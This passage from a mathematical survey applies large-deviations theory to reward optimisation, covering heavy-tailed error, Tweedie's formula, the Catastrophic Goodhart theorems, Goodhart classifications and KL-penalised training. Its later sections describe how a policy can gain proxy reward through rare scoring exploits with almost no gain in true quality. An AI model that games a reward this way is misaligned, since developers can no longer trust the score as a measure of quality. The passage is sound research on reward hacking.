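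The probability also falls more slowly above the critical excess. Each further 100 of excess divides the probability by about 21 just below that point and by about 2.8 just above it. Smith describes this as a corner in the rate function, because the function is continuous but its slope drops abruptly, to a third of its previous value when α = ½.

The critical excess moves further into the tail as n grows. For this distribution it is 3.3 · n^(1/6) standard deviations, or 33 for a million draws.

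### Why the leading formula fails for moderate n

The formula for the transition includes only the part of the negative log-probability that grows like n^(α/(2−α)). For α = ½ this is n^(1/3), which is only 10 for a thousand draws and 100 for a million. The formula omits other terms, including log n, which arises because any of the n draws could be the jump. This term becomes negligible relative to n^(1/3) as n grows, but for a thousand draws it is 6.9.

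Smith compared the formula with a numerical calculation of the exact distribution for 201 draws with α = ½, using both the symmetric density and its one-sided version. The formula underestimated probabilities by several orders of magnitude near and beyond the critical excess. For stretched exponentials in general, Smith finds errors of this size with as many as 10,000 draws, and notes that the leading formula often becomes accurate only at about 100,000 draws or more. Some of the affected events have probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ or higher, so they could occur in real experiments.

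Smith then derived corrections from four sources:

1. The collective part is not exactly Gaussian, so its cost needs further terms in the third, fourth and higher powers of the excess.
2. The factors in front of the exponentials matter, including the n possible positions of the jump.
3. The jump does not have to be exactly the best size, and nearby sizes add to the probability.
4. Near the critical excess, the two patterns have similar probabilities, which must be added together.

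The corrected formula, with terms up to the sixth power, agreed closely with the exact distribution for 201 draws. At the critical excess, the density it gives is tens of thousands of times that of the leading formula.

The terms of the first correction come from expanding Cramér's rate function around the mean, which is surprising because that function is zero everywhere above the mean for heavy-tailed draws. Smith explains that no draw is very large in a collective deviation, so cutting off the far tail hardly changes the probability. Cramér's theorem applies after the cut, and the first few coefficients of its expansion nearly match those calculated from the original distribution's moments. The full series diverges, so only the first few terms can be used.

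These terms can be large. In the two-sided example, the kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance) is 25.2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. For 1,000 draws with an excess of 3,650, the fourth-power term alone makes a collective deviation about 90,000 times as likely, though later terms partly offset this. The other corrections increase the probability of a jump by an even larger factor, so the two patterns become equally likely at a lower excess than the leading formula predicts, around 3,300. The probability of an excess that large is about 10⁻¹⁸, so any high total of 1,000 such draws that someone observes is almost certainly a collective deviation.

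At the transition scale, the third-power correction vanishes as n grows only if α is below ½. A symmetric distribution has no third-power term, and its fourth-power term vanishes if α is below ⅔. Above these thresholds, the corrections multiply the probability by a factor that grows without limit, even though the leading formula remains correct for the logarithm. Smith's rule is to keep terms up to the power (2 − α)/(1 − α), rounded down, which is the eleventh power when α = 0.9.

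### Corrections from the big-jump side

Smith's expansion is for a large number of draws. Bassanoni and Hamdi (2026), in *Beyond the Big Jump*, instead fix the number of draws and expand for large x, starting from the single-big-jump formula. Their main correction has a simple explanation. If the other draws together exceed their mean by v, the jump only has to supply x − v, which is about exp(αx^(α−1) · v) times as likely as supplying x. The ordinary variation of v has variance close to nσ². Averaging the exponential over this variation, which is approximately Gaussian, multiplies the single-jump estimate by about

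exp(n · α²σ² · x^(2α−2)/2)

The factor is greater than 1 because the other draws raise the probability more when they help than they lower it when they hinder. It approaches 1 only if x is much larger than n^(1/(2−2α)). Ercolani and colleagues give the same condition for the plain formula n · P(X = x) to hold for whole-number draws. For α = ½, this is the threshold of order n given earlier, which is well above the order n^(2/3) at which the patterns switch.

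The correction explains most of the error in the earlier example, which had 10,000 draws with tail exp(−√x) and an excess of 10,000, well above the critical excess of about 5,100. The most likely jump is about 8,900, and the other draws supply the remaining 1,100. The factor above is exp(2.5), or about 12, in this example. The true factor is about 17, and higher-order corrections account for the difference.

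Bassanoni and Hamdi calculate the higher-order terms for symmetric stretched exponentials. Their series also diverges eventually, so for each x they stop at the smallest term. In tests with 30 draws and exponents of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the truncated series closely matched a numerical calculation, even for x well below the range where the plain formula is accurate. The expansion reproduces the transition scale n^(1/(2−α)) without using the central limit theorem. But it describes only the outcomes with a jump, so it does not reproduce the corner where the collective pattern takes over.

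### Light-tailed terms that depend on each other

The same transition can occur when every term is light-tailed, if the terms are strongly dependent. Defaveri and Smith (2026), in *Dynamical phase transition for a logarithm observable in chaotic systems*, study sequences of numbers between 0 and 1 in which each number determines the next. In their main example, the next number is twice the current one, with any whole part dropped. The starting number is random, and each number u in the sequence contributes a term −log u to the sum. Each term by itself has an exponential distribution with mean 1. If the terms were independent, a high average would be a collective deviation.

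A very small number, however, needs many doublings to become large again, and each number along the way adds a large term. If u is 10⁻¹³, it starts a run of 44 terms that add up to about 660, whereas 44 terms usually add up to about 44. More generally, a first term of size m has probability exp(−m) and starts a run whose total is proportional to m². The total therefore has a tail like exp(−c√x) for some constant c, which is a stretched exponential with α = ½.

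Defaveri and Smith find the same transition for this sum as for independent stretched-exponential draws. Up to a critical excess of order n^(2/3), the whole sequence contributes and the probability is approximately Gaussian. Beyond it, a small fraction of the terms supplies a substantial part of the excess. This jump is spread over a run of individually much smaller terms, so a search for one enormous term would miss it. They find the same form, with different constants, for two other chaotic rules.

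### Power laws have no intermediate split

For power-law draws with finite variance, the largest draw makes up almost all or almost none of the excess near the threshold, as the previous section noted for exact totals. Berger and colleagues prove the same when the total only has to reach a given level. If a single big jump accounts for a fraction s of the probability, then in the limit the largest draw's share of the excess is 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s.

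The difference comes from how much more likely a jump becomes when it is smaller. For a tail like x^(−β), the threshold is of order √(n · log n). The probability that some draw reaches a fixed fraction of that size is about n^(1−β/2), whatever the fraction, apart from factors that grow or shrink much more slowly. A smaller jump is therefore barely more likely, and it leaves an excess that the other draws are unlikely to supply. For a stretched exponential, a jump one third smaller is substantially more likely, so the most likely way to reach the threshold can be a split between one jump and many small deviations.

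For any realistic number of draws, s changes gradually from near 0 to near 1. For a million draws from the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x³, adding the Gaussian and single-jump estimates gives the following approximate probabilities.

| Excess, in standard deviations | Probability of at least this excess | Fraction s due to a single big jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |
| 4.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 52% |
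| 4.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% |

These events are rare but observable, unlike the one-in-10¹⁸ event at which the thousand stretched-exponential draws switched patterns. A set of high totals near the power-law threshold would contain both patterns, so its average would not describe either one. As in the earlier Pareto example, totals that come from a jump overshoot the required level by much more than totals without one. For a required excess of 3,550, the results of Berger and colleagues give an average overshoot of about 200 without a jump. With a jump, the excess has a 2^(−β) chance, here one in eight, of being at least twice the required one.

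For tails between these two families, the jump can also take either all of the excess or none of it in the limit. Ercolani and colleagues treat tails like exp(−(log x)^β) with β above 2, which are lighter than the lognormal but heavier than any stretched exponential. The patterns switch at an excess of order √(n · (log n)^β), and the jump's share at that point tends to 1. However, the other draws' share shrinks only like β/log n. For β = 3 and a million draws, it is still roughly a fifth of the excess, so a finite sample can show a split between the jump and the other draws that disappears in the limit.

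## Which of two unlike terms takes up a large total

In most of the sums so far, all the terms had the same distribution, but the true quality V of an output and the error X in its score may have very different tails. Suppose for now that V and X are independent. If the proxy reward U = V + X is very high, how high is V on average?

### A formula for expected quality

If V has a standard normal distribution (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), one formula answers this for every distribution of the error. Let φ be the standard normal density and f the density of U. For a given error X, the score equals u only if the quality is u − X, so f(u) is the expected value of φ(u − X). The slope of φ at v is −v · φ(v), so differentiating f gives

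f′(u) = −E[(u − X) · φ(u − X)]

Here u − X is the quality, and the factor φ(u − X) weights each error by how easily V can supply the rest of the total. Dividing by f(u) turns this weighted sum into an average, which is the mean of V given that U = u:

E[V | U = u] = −(d/du) log f(u)

Expected quality is therefore the rate at which the log density of the score falls at u. Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) gives it for a Gaussian term of any variance, where the rate is multiplied by that variance, and notes that the other term can have any distribution. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) credits Polson with extending the formula to general errors in 1991, and related results go back to Masreliez in 1975.

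Four kinds of error give very different answers.

- If the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², U is Gaussian with variance 1 + σ², and the expected quality is u/(1 + σ²).
- If the error is exponential with rate λ, the density of U falls like exp(−λu) for large u, and the expected quality approaches λ.
- If the error has the tail exp(−√x), the expected quality is about 1/(2√u).
- If the error has a Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), the expected quality is about 2/u.

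| Error | Expected quality for large u | At u = 10 | At u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | u/2 | 5 | 50 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stretched exponential, tail exp(−√x) | 1/(2√u) | 0.21 | 0.055 |
| Cauchy | 2/u | 0.20 | 0.020 |

With Cauchy error, expected quality rises to about 0.75 at a score near 2.5 and then falls back towards zero. An output that scores 100 is therefore worse, on average, than one that scores 2.5.

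Selection often accepts every score above some threshold t. Adding up the formula over all scores above t gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = f(t) / P(U ≥ t)

The right-hand side is the hazard rate of U, which measures how fast the tail of U falls at t. If expected quality stays near q between t and t + 1, the chance of exceeding t + 1 is about exp(−q) times the chance of exceeding t. For a long-tailed score, this ratio approaches 1 as t grows, so expected quality approaches the average. For Cauchy error, expected quality given a score above t is about 1/t, half its value given a score of exactly t, because scores above t tend to exceed it by a lot.

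### Matching the slopes of two costs

The argument about negative log densities from the first section explains these results. At the most likely division of a total u between the quality V and the error X, moving a little from one term to the other barely changes their joint density, so the two negative log densities have the same slope. For a standard normal V, the negative log density is v²/2 plus a constant, which has slope v, so the most likely quality equals the slope of the error's negative log density.

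For Gaussian error, that slope keeps rising, and so does V. For exponential error, the slope is always λ. Once V reaches λ, another unit of quality would lower the probability more than another unit of error would, so any further increase in the total comes from the error. For heavy-tailed error, the slope falls as the error grows, and V falls with it.

If the error is exponential with rate λ, an output of quality v scores above t with probability proportional to exp(λv), as long as v is below t. Conditioning on a high score therefore tilts the whole distribution of V by θ = λ, provided that its moment-generating function is finite there. The Gibbs conditioning principle uses the same operation, but here the strength of the tilt depends on the error's rate and does not increase with the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,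 prove a case of this in which quality is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold exceeds 1, raising it has no effect on expected quality. Their formula puts this plateau at 0.58 for λ = 1 and 0.90 for λ = 10, compared with an unconditional mean of 0.5.

### Growing without limit and getting a fair share

Efron's 1965 theorem implies that if V and X are independent and both log-concave, expected quality never falls as U rises. Saumard and Wellner's review, *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), states the theorem for any number of terms and gives a new proof for two. Gaussian and exponential densities are log-concave, but the Cauchy density is not, so the theorem doesn't rule out the decline from 0.75.

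Efron's theorem guarantees only that expected quality does not fall. With exponential error it levels off at λ. Even when it grows without limit, its share of the total may shrink to nothing. Suppose V has a tail like exp(−v⁴), X has a tail like exp(−x²), and the total is 1,000. Setting the slopes equal gives

4v³ = 2(1,000 − v)

so V is about 7.9 and the error is about 992. If the total rises to a million, V reaches only about 79. Quality grows like the cube root of the score, and its share falls from 0.8% to 0.008%. Both densities are log-concave, a property that makes two *identical* terms split a large total evenly under Lehtomaa's theorem. For unlike terms it gives no such assurance.

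An output with V near 8 would still be extraordinary, because under this distribution quality exceeds 1 only about 37% of the time and exceeds 7.9 with probability about exp(−3,900). The gain is huge compared with ordinary outputs but tiny compared with the gain one might infer from the score. If the tails were swapped, quality would be about 992 and the error about 8.

### Outliers in statistics

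Statisticians studied the heavy-tailed case long before anyone applied it to rewards. Suppose V is an unknown quantity with a prior distribution, and U is a measurement of V with error X. If U is very far from any value the prior makes plausible, the prior and the measurement conflict. Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979 gave conditions under which the posterior distribution then depends on only one of the two.

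With heavy-tailed error, the posterior for V returns to the prior as the observation becomes more extreme. A result in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) explains why. For an extreme observation u, the density of the error needed to produce it is nearly the same for every plausible value of V, so observing u no longer favors one value over another. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, prove results of this kind for subexponential errors and priors with lighter tails.

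This helps a statistician, because one faulty reading can't ruin the estimate, but for a reward it means that a high enough score gives no information about quality. O'Hagan and Pericchi review the proofs in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and caution that they fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use.

Andrade and Omey also consider a prior whose tail is a constant multiple α of the error's tail. The density of a very large U is then 1 + α times the density of the error alone, so the error is the large term with probability 1/(1 + α), and quality is the large term otherwise. If α = 1, about half of the outputs with a very high score have a quality close to that score, and the other half are of ordinary quality. If V and X have the same distribution, the expected quality is exactly u/2. This is also true for two standard normal terms, but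 in that case almost every output with that score has a quality within about 1.4 of u/2. The same average gain can therefore come from uniformly better outputs or from a mixture of excellent and ordinary ones.

### Two theorems about a high threshold

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results for the reward problem that no longer require V to be normally distributed. They model optimization as conditioning on U ≥ t and let t grow. They suggest this conditioning could describe an agent that picks at random among all acceptable actions. They also study optimization under a KL penalty, which the next section covers.

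Their Theorem 5 concerns heavy-tailed error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that

- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, and
- t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V], so in the limit, selecting for a high score does not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

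The proof tracks how conditioning changes the density of V. The new density is proportional to the old one times Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t), which is the chance of passing the threshold with a quality of v relative to the chance with a quality of zero. Since X is long-tailed, there is a distance h that grows with t, but slowly enough that Q stays close to 1 between −h and h. For example, if the error has the tail 1/x² and t is 10,000, h could be 100, because Q(100) is about 1.02. Kwa and colleagues then divide the possible values of V into four regions.

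1. **V at or below −h.** Here Q is less than 1, so conditioning makes these values even rarer. They contribute almost nothing to the mean, because V has a finite mean and h grows without limit.
2. **V between −h and h.** Conditioning barely changes the shape of the density here. This region contains almost all of the probability and supplies nearly all of the ordinary mean.
3. **V between h and t − h.** To pass the threshold, V and X must both be fairly large. For a subexponential X and a lighter-tailed V, the chance of this is much smaller than P(X > t)/t. Since V is below t, the contribution to the mean vanishes.
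4. **V above t − h.** Quality alone nearly reaches the threshold. The tail condition makes this so much rarer than a large error that even multiplying by V leaves a negligible contribution.

The last condition requires more than a lighter tail for V because rare, very large values can strongly affect a mean. Suppose the error has the tail 1/x² and quality has the tail 1/v^2.5. At t = 10,000, quality is the large term in only about 1% of the outputs that pass, but it averages nearly 17,000 in those outputs, which adds more than 160 to expected quality. As t grows, that proportion tends to zero while expected quality rises without limit. If the tail of V is instead 1/v³, which at t is exactly t times lighter than the error's, expected quality approaches 3, twice its usual value. For power laws, the requirement that p exceed 1 can therefore hardly be weakened.

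Theorem 6 gives the opposite conclusion when the error X is very light-tailed. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit as t does.

This holds because, for any level c, outputs of quality below c need at least one more unit of error to pass than outputs of quality above c + 1. The condition on X makes that extra unit arbitrarily improbable as t grows. Since some outputs of the base policy exceed c + 1, they eventually outnumber the worse ones that pass by any desired factor. The few bad outputs that pass cannot lower the mean much, because the better ones among them are more likely to pass. Expected quality therefore exceeds any fixed c once the threshold is high enough. The argument gives no rate of growth, so it applies equally to a quality of u/2 and to the quality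 of 8 at a score of 1,000.

The theorems do not cover exponential error. It is light-tailed, but the ratio in Theorem 6 stays at exp(−λ) instead of tending to zero, and the mean of a normal V then levels off at λ as the total grows. So an error can be light-tailed and independent of quality and still limit how much selection can raise quality.

Kwa and colleagues checked the theorems by simulating best-of-N selection, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They varied N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials. Quality had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 except in one case with infinite variance, so that most of the ordinary variation in scores came from quality. With normal error, quality rose steadily with N. With lognormal error, or error from a Student t distribution (which has power-law tails), quality rose at first, then began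 to decline in five of six combinations when N reached around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, quality peaked near the upper end of the range of N. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, quality never rose significantly above zero.

The decline in most of these cases began at values of N that developers could easily use. In the sixth case, a test with a few thousand samples would have shown only improvement.

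### When the error depends on the quality

Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. Their counterexample shows that two weaker assumptions, light tails and no bias, are not enough. Quality, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At every level of quality, the error averages zero and has a light tail.

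A score of 100 can come from a V of 100 with no error, which has a density of roughly exp(−5,000), or from a V near 1 with an error of about 99, which has a density of roughly exp(−1,225). The second is far more likely. Quality never exceeds a fixed level as the threshold grows. By Theorem 6, it would grow without limit if the same kind of error were independent of V.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out to 1. Between −1 and 1, a higher V means that a smaller error is enough to reach the threshold, so V concentrates near 1. Its mean is already about 0.96 at a threshold of 100. A small change to the example gives a limit of 0. If the standard deviation of the error is 2/√(1 + v²), it is largest at V = 0 and shrinks smoothly on either side, and very high scores come from outputs of average quality. If the standard deviation peaks at V = −3 instead, very high scores come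 from outputs of quality near −3. Selection then gives worse outputs than no selection, even though the error has no heavy tail at any level of quality.

In each version, high scores come from the levels of quality at which large errors are most likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same mechanism to get an extreme result with power-law errors. In their example, quality is never positive, and its negative follows an exponential distribution. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality, but its density falls like x^(−5) at quality 0 and more slowly as quality decreases, with the exponent approaching −4. As the score threshold rises, expected quality among the cases that pass it falls to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

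They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much its past suggestions shape a user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scores highest on the proxy reaches only 986 on the true goal, while the best setting reaches 56,539. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows that a proxy can correlate strongly with the true goal overall and still be a poor guide to which settings are best.

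Higher totals can go with higher expected values of each term even when the terms are dependent. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) extends Efron's result to some pairs that are neither independent nor log-concave.

### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify outcomes by the correlation between quality and score among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if this correlation approaches zero and "strong" if it becomes negative.

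With power-law error, the correlation between score and quality among outputs that pass the threshold becomes negative, even if error and quality are independent. A low-quality output needs a larger error to pass, and the higher the level a power-law error must exceed, the further it exceeds that level on average. Low-quality outputs that pass therefore have higher scores on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected quality of outputs that pass first rises with the threshold and then falls back to the ordinary average. They suggest that selecting less than about the top 14% may already be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99. In one example where error and quality both follow power laws, the harm starts only at about the top one in four million.

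Their computations for lognormal error show expected quality rising, falling and then rising again to a higher level. They could not prove this and doubted that the numbers were reliable. The second rise, whatever its cause, cannot last, because a lognormal error and a bounded quality meet all the conditions of Theorem 5.

Correlation among top scorers can be a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between quality and score is 0.71 overall but only about 0.19 among the top millionth of scores. The average quality of that top millionth is still about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation tends to zero while average quality keeps rising.

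In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore also consider expected quality. They add a "benign" category and redefine the strong case as one in which quality falls to its lowest possible value.

| Category | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Quality approaches its maximum and the score remains informative | Independent power laws, with a heavier tail for quality |
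| Benign | Quality approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the score fades to zero | Independent Gaussian quality and error |
| Weak | Expected quality stays below some level short of its maximum | Gaussian quality with independent exponential or Cauchy error |
| Strong | Expected quality approaches its minimum | El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with a limit of minus infinity |

Under these definitions, independent power-law error with uniformly distributed quality is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang called it strong. Selection loses its benefit, but quality does not fall below the ordinary average.

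Majka and El-Mhamdi then allow the error to depend on quality. In their first case, the two are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances a for quality and b for error, and covariance c. For a high threshold m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that quality has a larger variance than error, which makes the slope positive, and conclude that the outcome is benign whatever the covariance. A negative covariance can even help. If quality has variance a = 1, error has variance b = ¼, and their covariance is c = −0.4, each further unit of score brings 1.33 units of quality on average, because error tends to fall as quality rises and quality must make up the difference.

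Without the assumption that quality has the larger variance, strong Goodhart can occur even when both terms are light-tailed. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −¼, so a threshold of 100 gives an expected quality of about −25. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize their result as showing that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both terms are light-tailed. This holds for jointly Gaussian terms when quality has the larger variance, but not in general. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the terms are light-tailed but not jointly Gaussian.

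In the second case, quality is exponential with mean 1 and the error tends to be larger when quality is low. Overall, the error follows a Pareto distribution with tail 1/x^(b−1) for x above 1, where b is now a number above 2. As the threshold m grows, expected quality falls to zero, its minimum, like 1/m^(b−1). At m = 100, it is about 10⁻⁴ for b = 3 and 10⁻⁸ for b = 5. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse here because a lighter-tailed error can reach 100 only if quality is extremely close to zero. When the terms are independent, a lighter tail tends to be safer.

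Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from such results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimization, because a real error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The theorems show only that strong Goodhart is possible under mild-looking assumptions. The known examples are constructions, and they don't show how often real errors are largest where quality is lowest.

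## What is being summed when a model is trained on a reward

Training on a reward involves at least three sums. The same change in a model can be spread over many terms of one sum and concentrated in a few terms of another.

- The average reward adds up the rewards of all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities.
- The reward of a single output may add up several components, such as ratings for correctness, clarity and tone.
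- The total gain from training adds up contributions from features of the outputs, such as length, formatting and the number of errors.

Suppose a model learns to put bulleted lists in every answer, and the reward model scores each answer 0.5 higher as a result. The gain is spread evenly across answers, but it all comes from one feature, the lists. Another model could gain the same 0.5 on average by exploiting a scoring flaw in one answer in 1,000, for an extra 500 each time.

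| What the model learns | Across outputs | Across components | Across features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists in every answer, which raise all the ratings a little | broad | broad | narrow |
| An exploit in one answer in 1,000 that inflates one rating | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| Fewer errors, clearer wording and better examples everywhere | broad | broad | broad |
| The same improvements, but only in answers written in Welsh | narrow | broad | broad |

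The division among features can be made exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that when training updates a policy, the average level of any fixed property of the outputs changes by the covariance between that property and ω, an output's new probability divided by its old one. Evolutionary biologists call this the Price equation. If the property is the reward, the covariance is the gain in average reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gain splits into one term per feature, equal to the feature's weight times the change in its average level. For example, if lists have a weight of 0.5 and spread from 20% of answers to 90%, they contribute 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the gain.

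A feature with zero weight adds nothing to the reward, but it can still become more common if it tends to occur in high-scoring outputs. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic, and the equation closely tracked changes in how often the model followed a user's wrong hints. Counting the features that changed could therefore overstate how many produced the gain.

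### The KL divergence needed for a higher average

The link with large deviations theory is exact for the average reward over outputs. For one prompt, let X be the reward of a random output from the base policy. An earlier section showed that any distribution with a mean of at least a has a KL divergence of at least I(a) from the distribution of X. A policy's divergence from the base policy is at least the divergence between their reward distributions, and these divergences are equal if the policy changes the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. The rate function I(a) is therefore the least KL divergence needed to raise the mean reward to a, or the greatest lower bound if no policy attains it.

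Suppose developers maximize the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence. Let P be the base policy, R any other policy, and Q the base policy tilted by θ = 1/β. The relation that Yu compared to Pythagoras' theorem then becomes

mean reward of R − β · KL(R, P) = β · Λ(1/β) − β · KL(R, Q)

Only the last term depends on R, and it is zero when R equals Q. The best penalised policy is therefore the tilted base policy, which gives each output a probability proportional to

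(its base probability) · exp(its reward / β)

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a tilted policy is also the unique optimum for a fixed KL budget. They show that any policy within the budget that gains nearly as much reward must be close to the optimum. If the reward is standard normal and the budget is 2 nats, the best possible gain is 2, and any policy within the budget that gains 1.9 is at most 0.2 nats from the optimum.

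By the Gibbs conditioning principle, the tilted policy is also the distribution of a single output from a long run of base-policy outputs whose rewards happen to average a. Training differs from such a run because it changes the distribution itself, making a high average normal. But the smallest change that achieves this average, measured by KL divergence, has the same form as a collective deviation, in which every output's probability shifts according to its reward.

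When true quality V and error are independent, the factor exp((V + X)/β), where X is now the error alone, splits into one factor for each, so the optimum tilts both by 1/β. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues states that if both are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. The result also requires moment-generating functions that are finite for every θ, which not all light-tailed distributions have. For example, if quality is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, an optimum exists only for β above 1. Expected quality at the optimum is 1/β, so it stays below 1, the same ceiling as when selecting outputs above a high threshold.

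In an idealised model, Cramér's theorem also applies within a single output. Yang and colleagues treat an output as a sequence of independent tokens (words or parts of words) and its reward as a sum over them. The optimal policy then tilts each token's distribution separately. For long outputs, best-of-N selection gives nearly the same result if log N equals the KL budget. With 100 tokens and a budget of 0.1 nats per token, N is about 22,000. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this to tokens that depend on those just before them. With a finite vocabulary, each token's reward is bounded, so a long output can gain in proportion to its length only if many tokens contribute. A real reward model, however, scores the whole answer, and a single sentence may determine most of the score.

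### When a higher average costs almost nothing

The rate function of a heavy-tailed reward is zero above the mean, so a large gain is possible at any positive KL divergence, however small. Kwa and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 by constructing distributions that achieve such gains.

1. Choose a high level t and scale up the probabilities of all rewards above t by a common factor, so that they add up to c/t. Scale down the rest to compensate.
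2. Rewards above t average more than t, so for large t the mean rises by about c or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

For example, a Pareto reward with tail 1/x³ has a mean of 1.5 and exceeds 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁹. If a policy raises that probability to 1/1,000, the mean roughly doubles, to 3, because rewards above 1,000 average 1,500. These rare outputs become a million times more likely, and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so they add 0.014 nats to the divergence. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which lowers the total to 0.013.

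The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, when the policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t. The mean rises by 1.5 for the Pareto reward and by 1.0 to 1.2 for the others.

| Level t | Exponential, exp(−x) | Stretched exponential, exp(−√x) | Pareto, 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.044 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00099 | 0.000027 |

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed rewards. For these, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in mean reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For example, a KL divergence of 0.013 nats lets a policy raise the mean of an exponentially distributed reward by about 17%.

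Together, the two theorems explain why a large gain in proxy reward can bring almost no gain in true quality. If true quality is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a divergence close to zero. By Theorem 2, a divergence that small can't raise expected quality much above its original level. This argument doesn't require quality and error to be independent.

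It does not show that training will find such a policy. With a heavy-tailed reward and a fixed penalty β, the objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the course of training. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which might still improve quality. If developers cap the divergence instead of penalizing it, Kwa and colleagues expect quality to end up near its original level. Once the reward is large, the easiest way to raise it further within the cap is to make exploits more extreme and give up quality.

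The result also depends on measuring change with KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace it with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. They prove that a fixed budget then limits the gain for stretched-exponential rewards.

For the Pareto reward, a policy whose reward exceeds 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 6.9 nats. The smallest such divergence that doubles the mean reward is 1.4 nats, and only 0.4% of the resulting gain comes from rewards above 1,000. The preference for rare, huge rewards therefore comes from combining a heavy tail with a KL penalty.

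### A highest possible reward

A model with a limited output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. (A later section covers the measured tails of reward models.)

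If the reward has a maximum, the tilted policy exists for every β, but it can change abruptly as β falls. Suppose every value of the Pareto reward above 1,000 is set to 1,000. At β = 60, the optimal policy gives about 2% of its probability to rewards above 500. At β = 40, it gives them about 99%, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 20 nats. The base policy gives these rewards a probability of less than one in 100 million.

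### Rarity in divergence and in training time

Evidence in a later section suggests that training may stop well before it reaches the optimum, so the path it takes matters. In policy-gradient methods, which are the most commonly used, the direct push on an output is proportional to its probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average.

For example, suppose a model has two behaviours, each with one adjustable parameter, and one is an exploit that has probability p and earns Δ more reward than the other. If training follows the exact gradient, the exploit's log-odds grow at the rate 2Δp(1 − p). While p is small, p therefore grows at about 2Δp², and the exploit takes a time of about 1/(2Δp) to become common. An exploit that starts a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long. By contrast, the KL divergence from the starting model to a policy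 that always uses the exploit is log(1/p), which only doubles when p falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

A larger reward does not make up for its rarity. For any reward with a finite mean, t · P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, so the probability of very large rewards falls faster than their size grows. If we treat all outputs with reward above t as one behaviour, Pareto rewards above 1,000 take about 100 times as long to become common as rewards above 100, although the table shows that they require less divergence.

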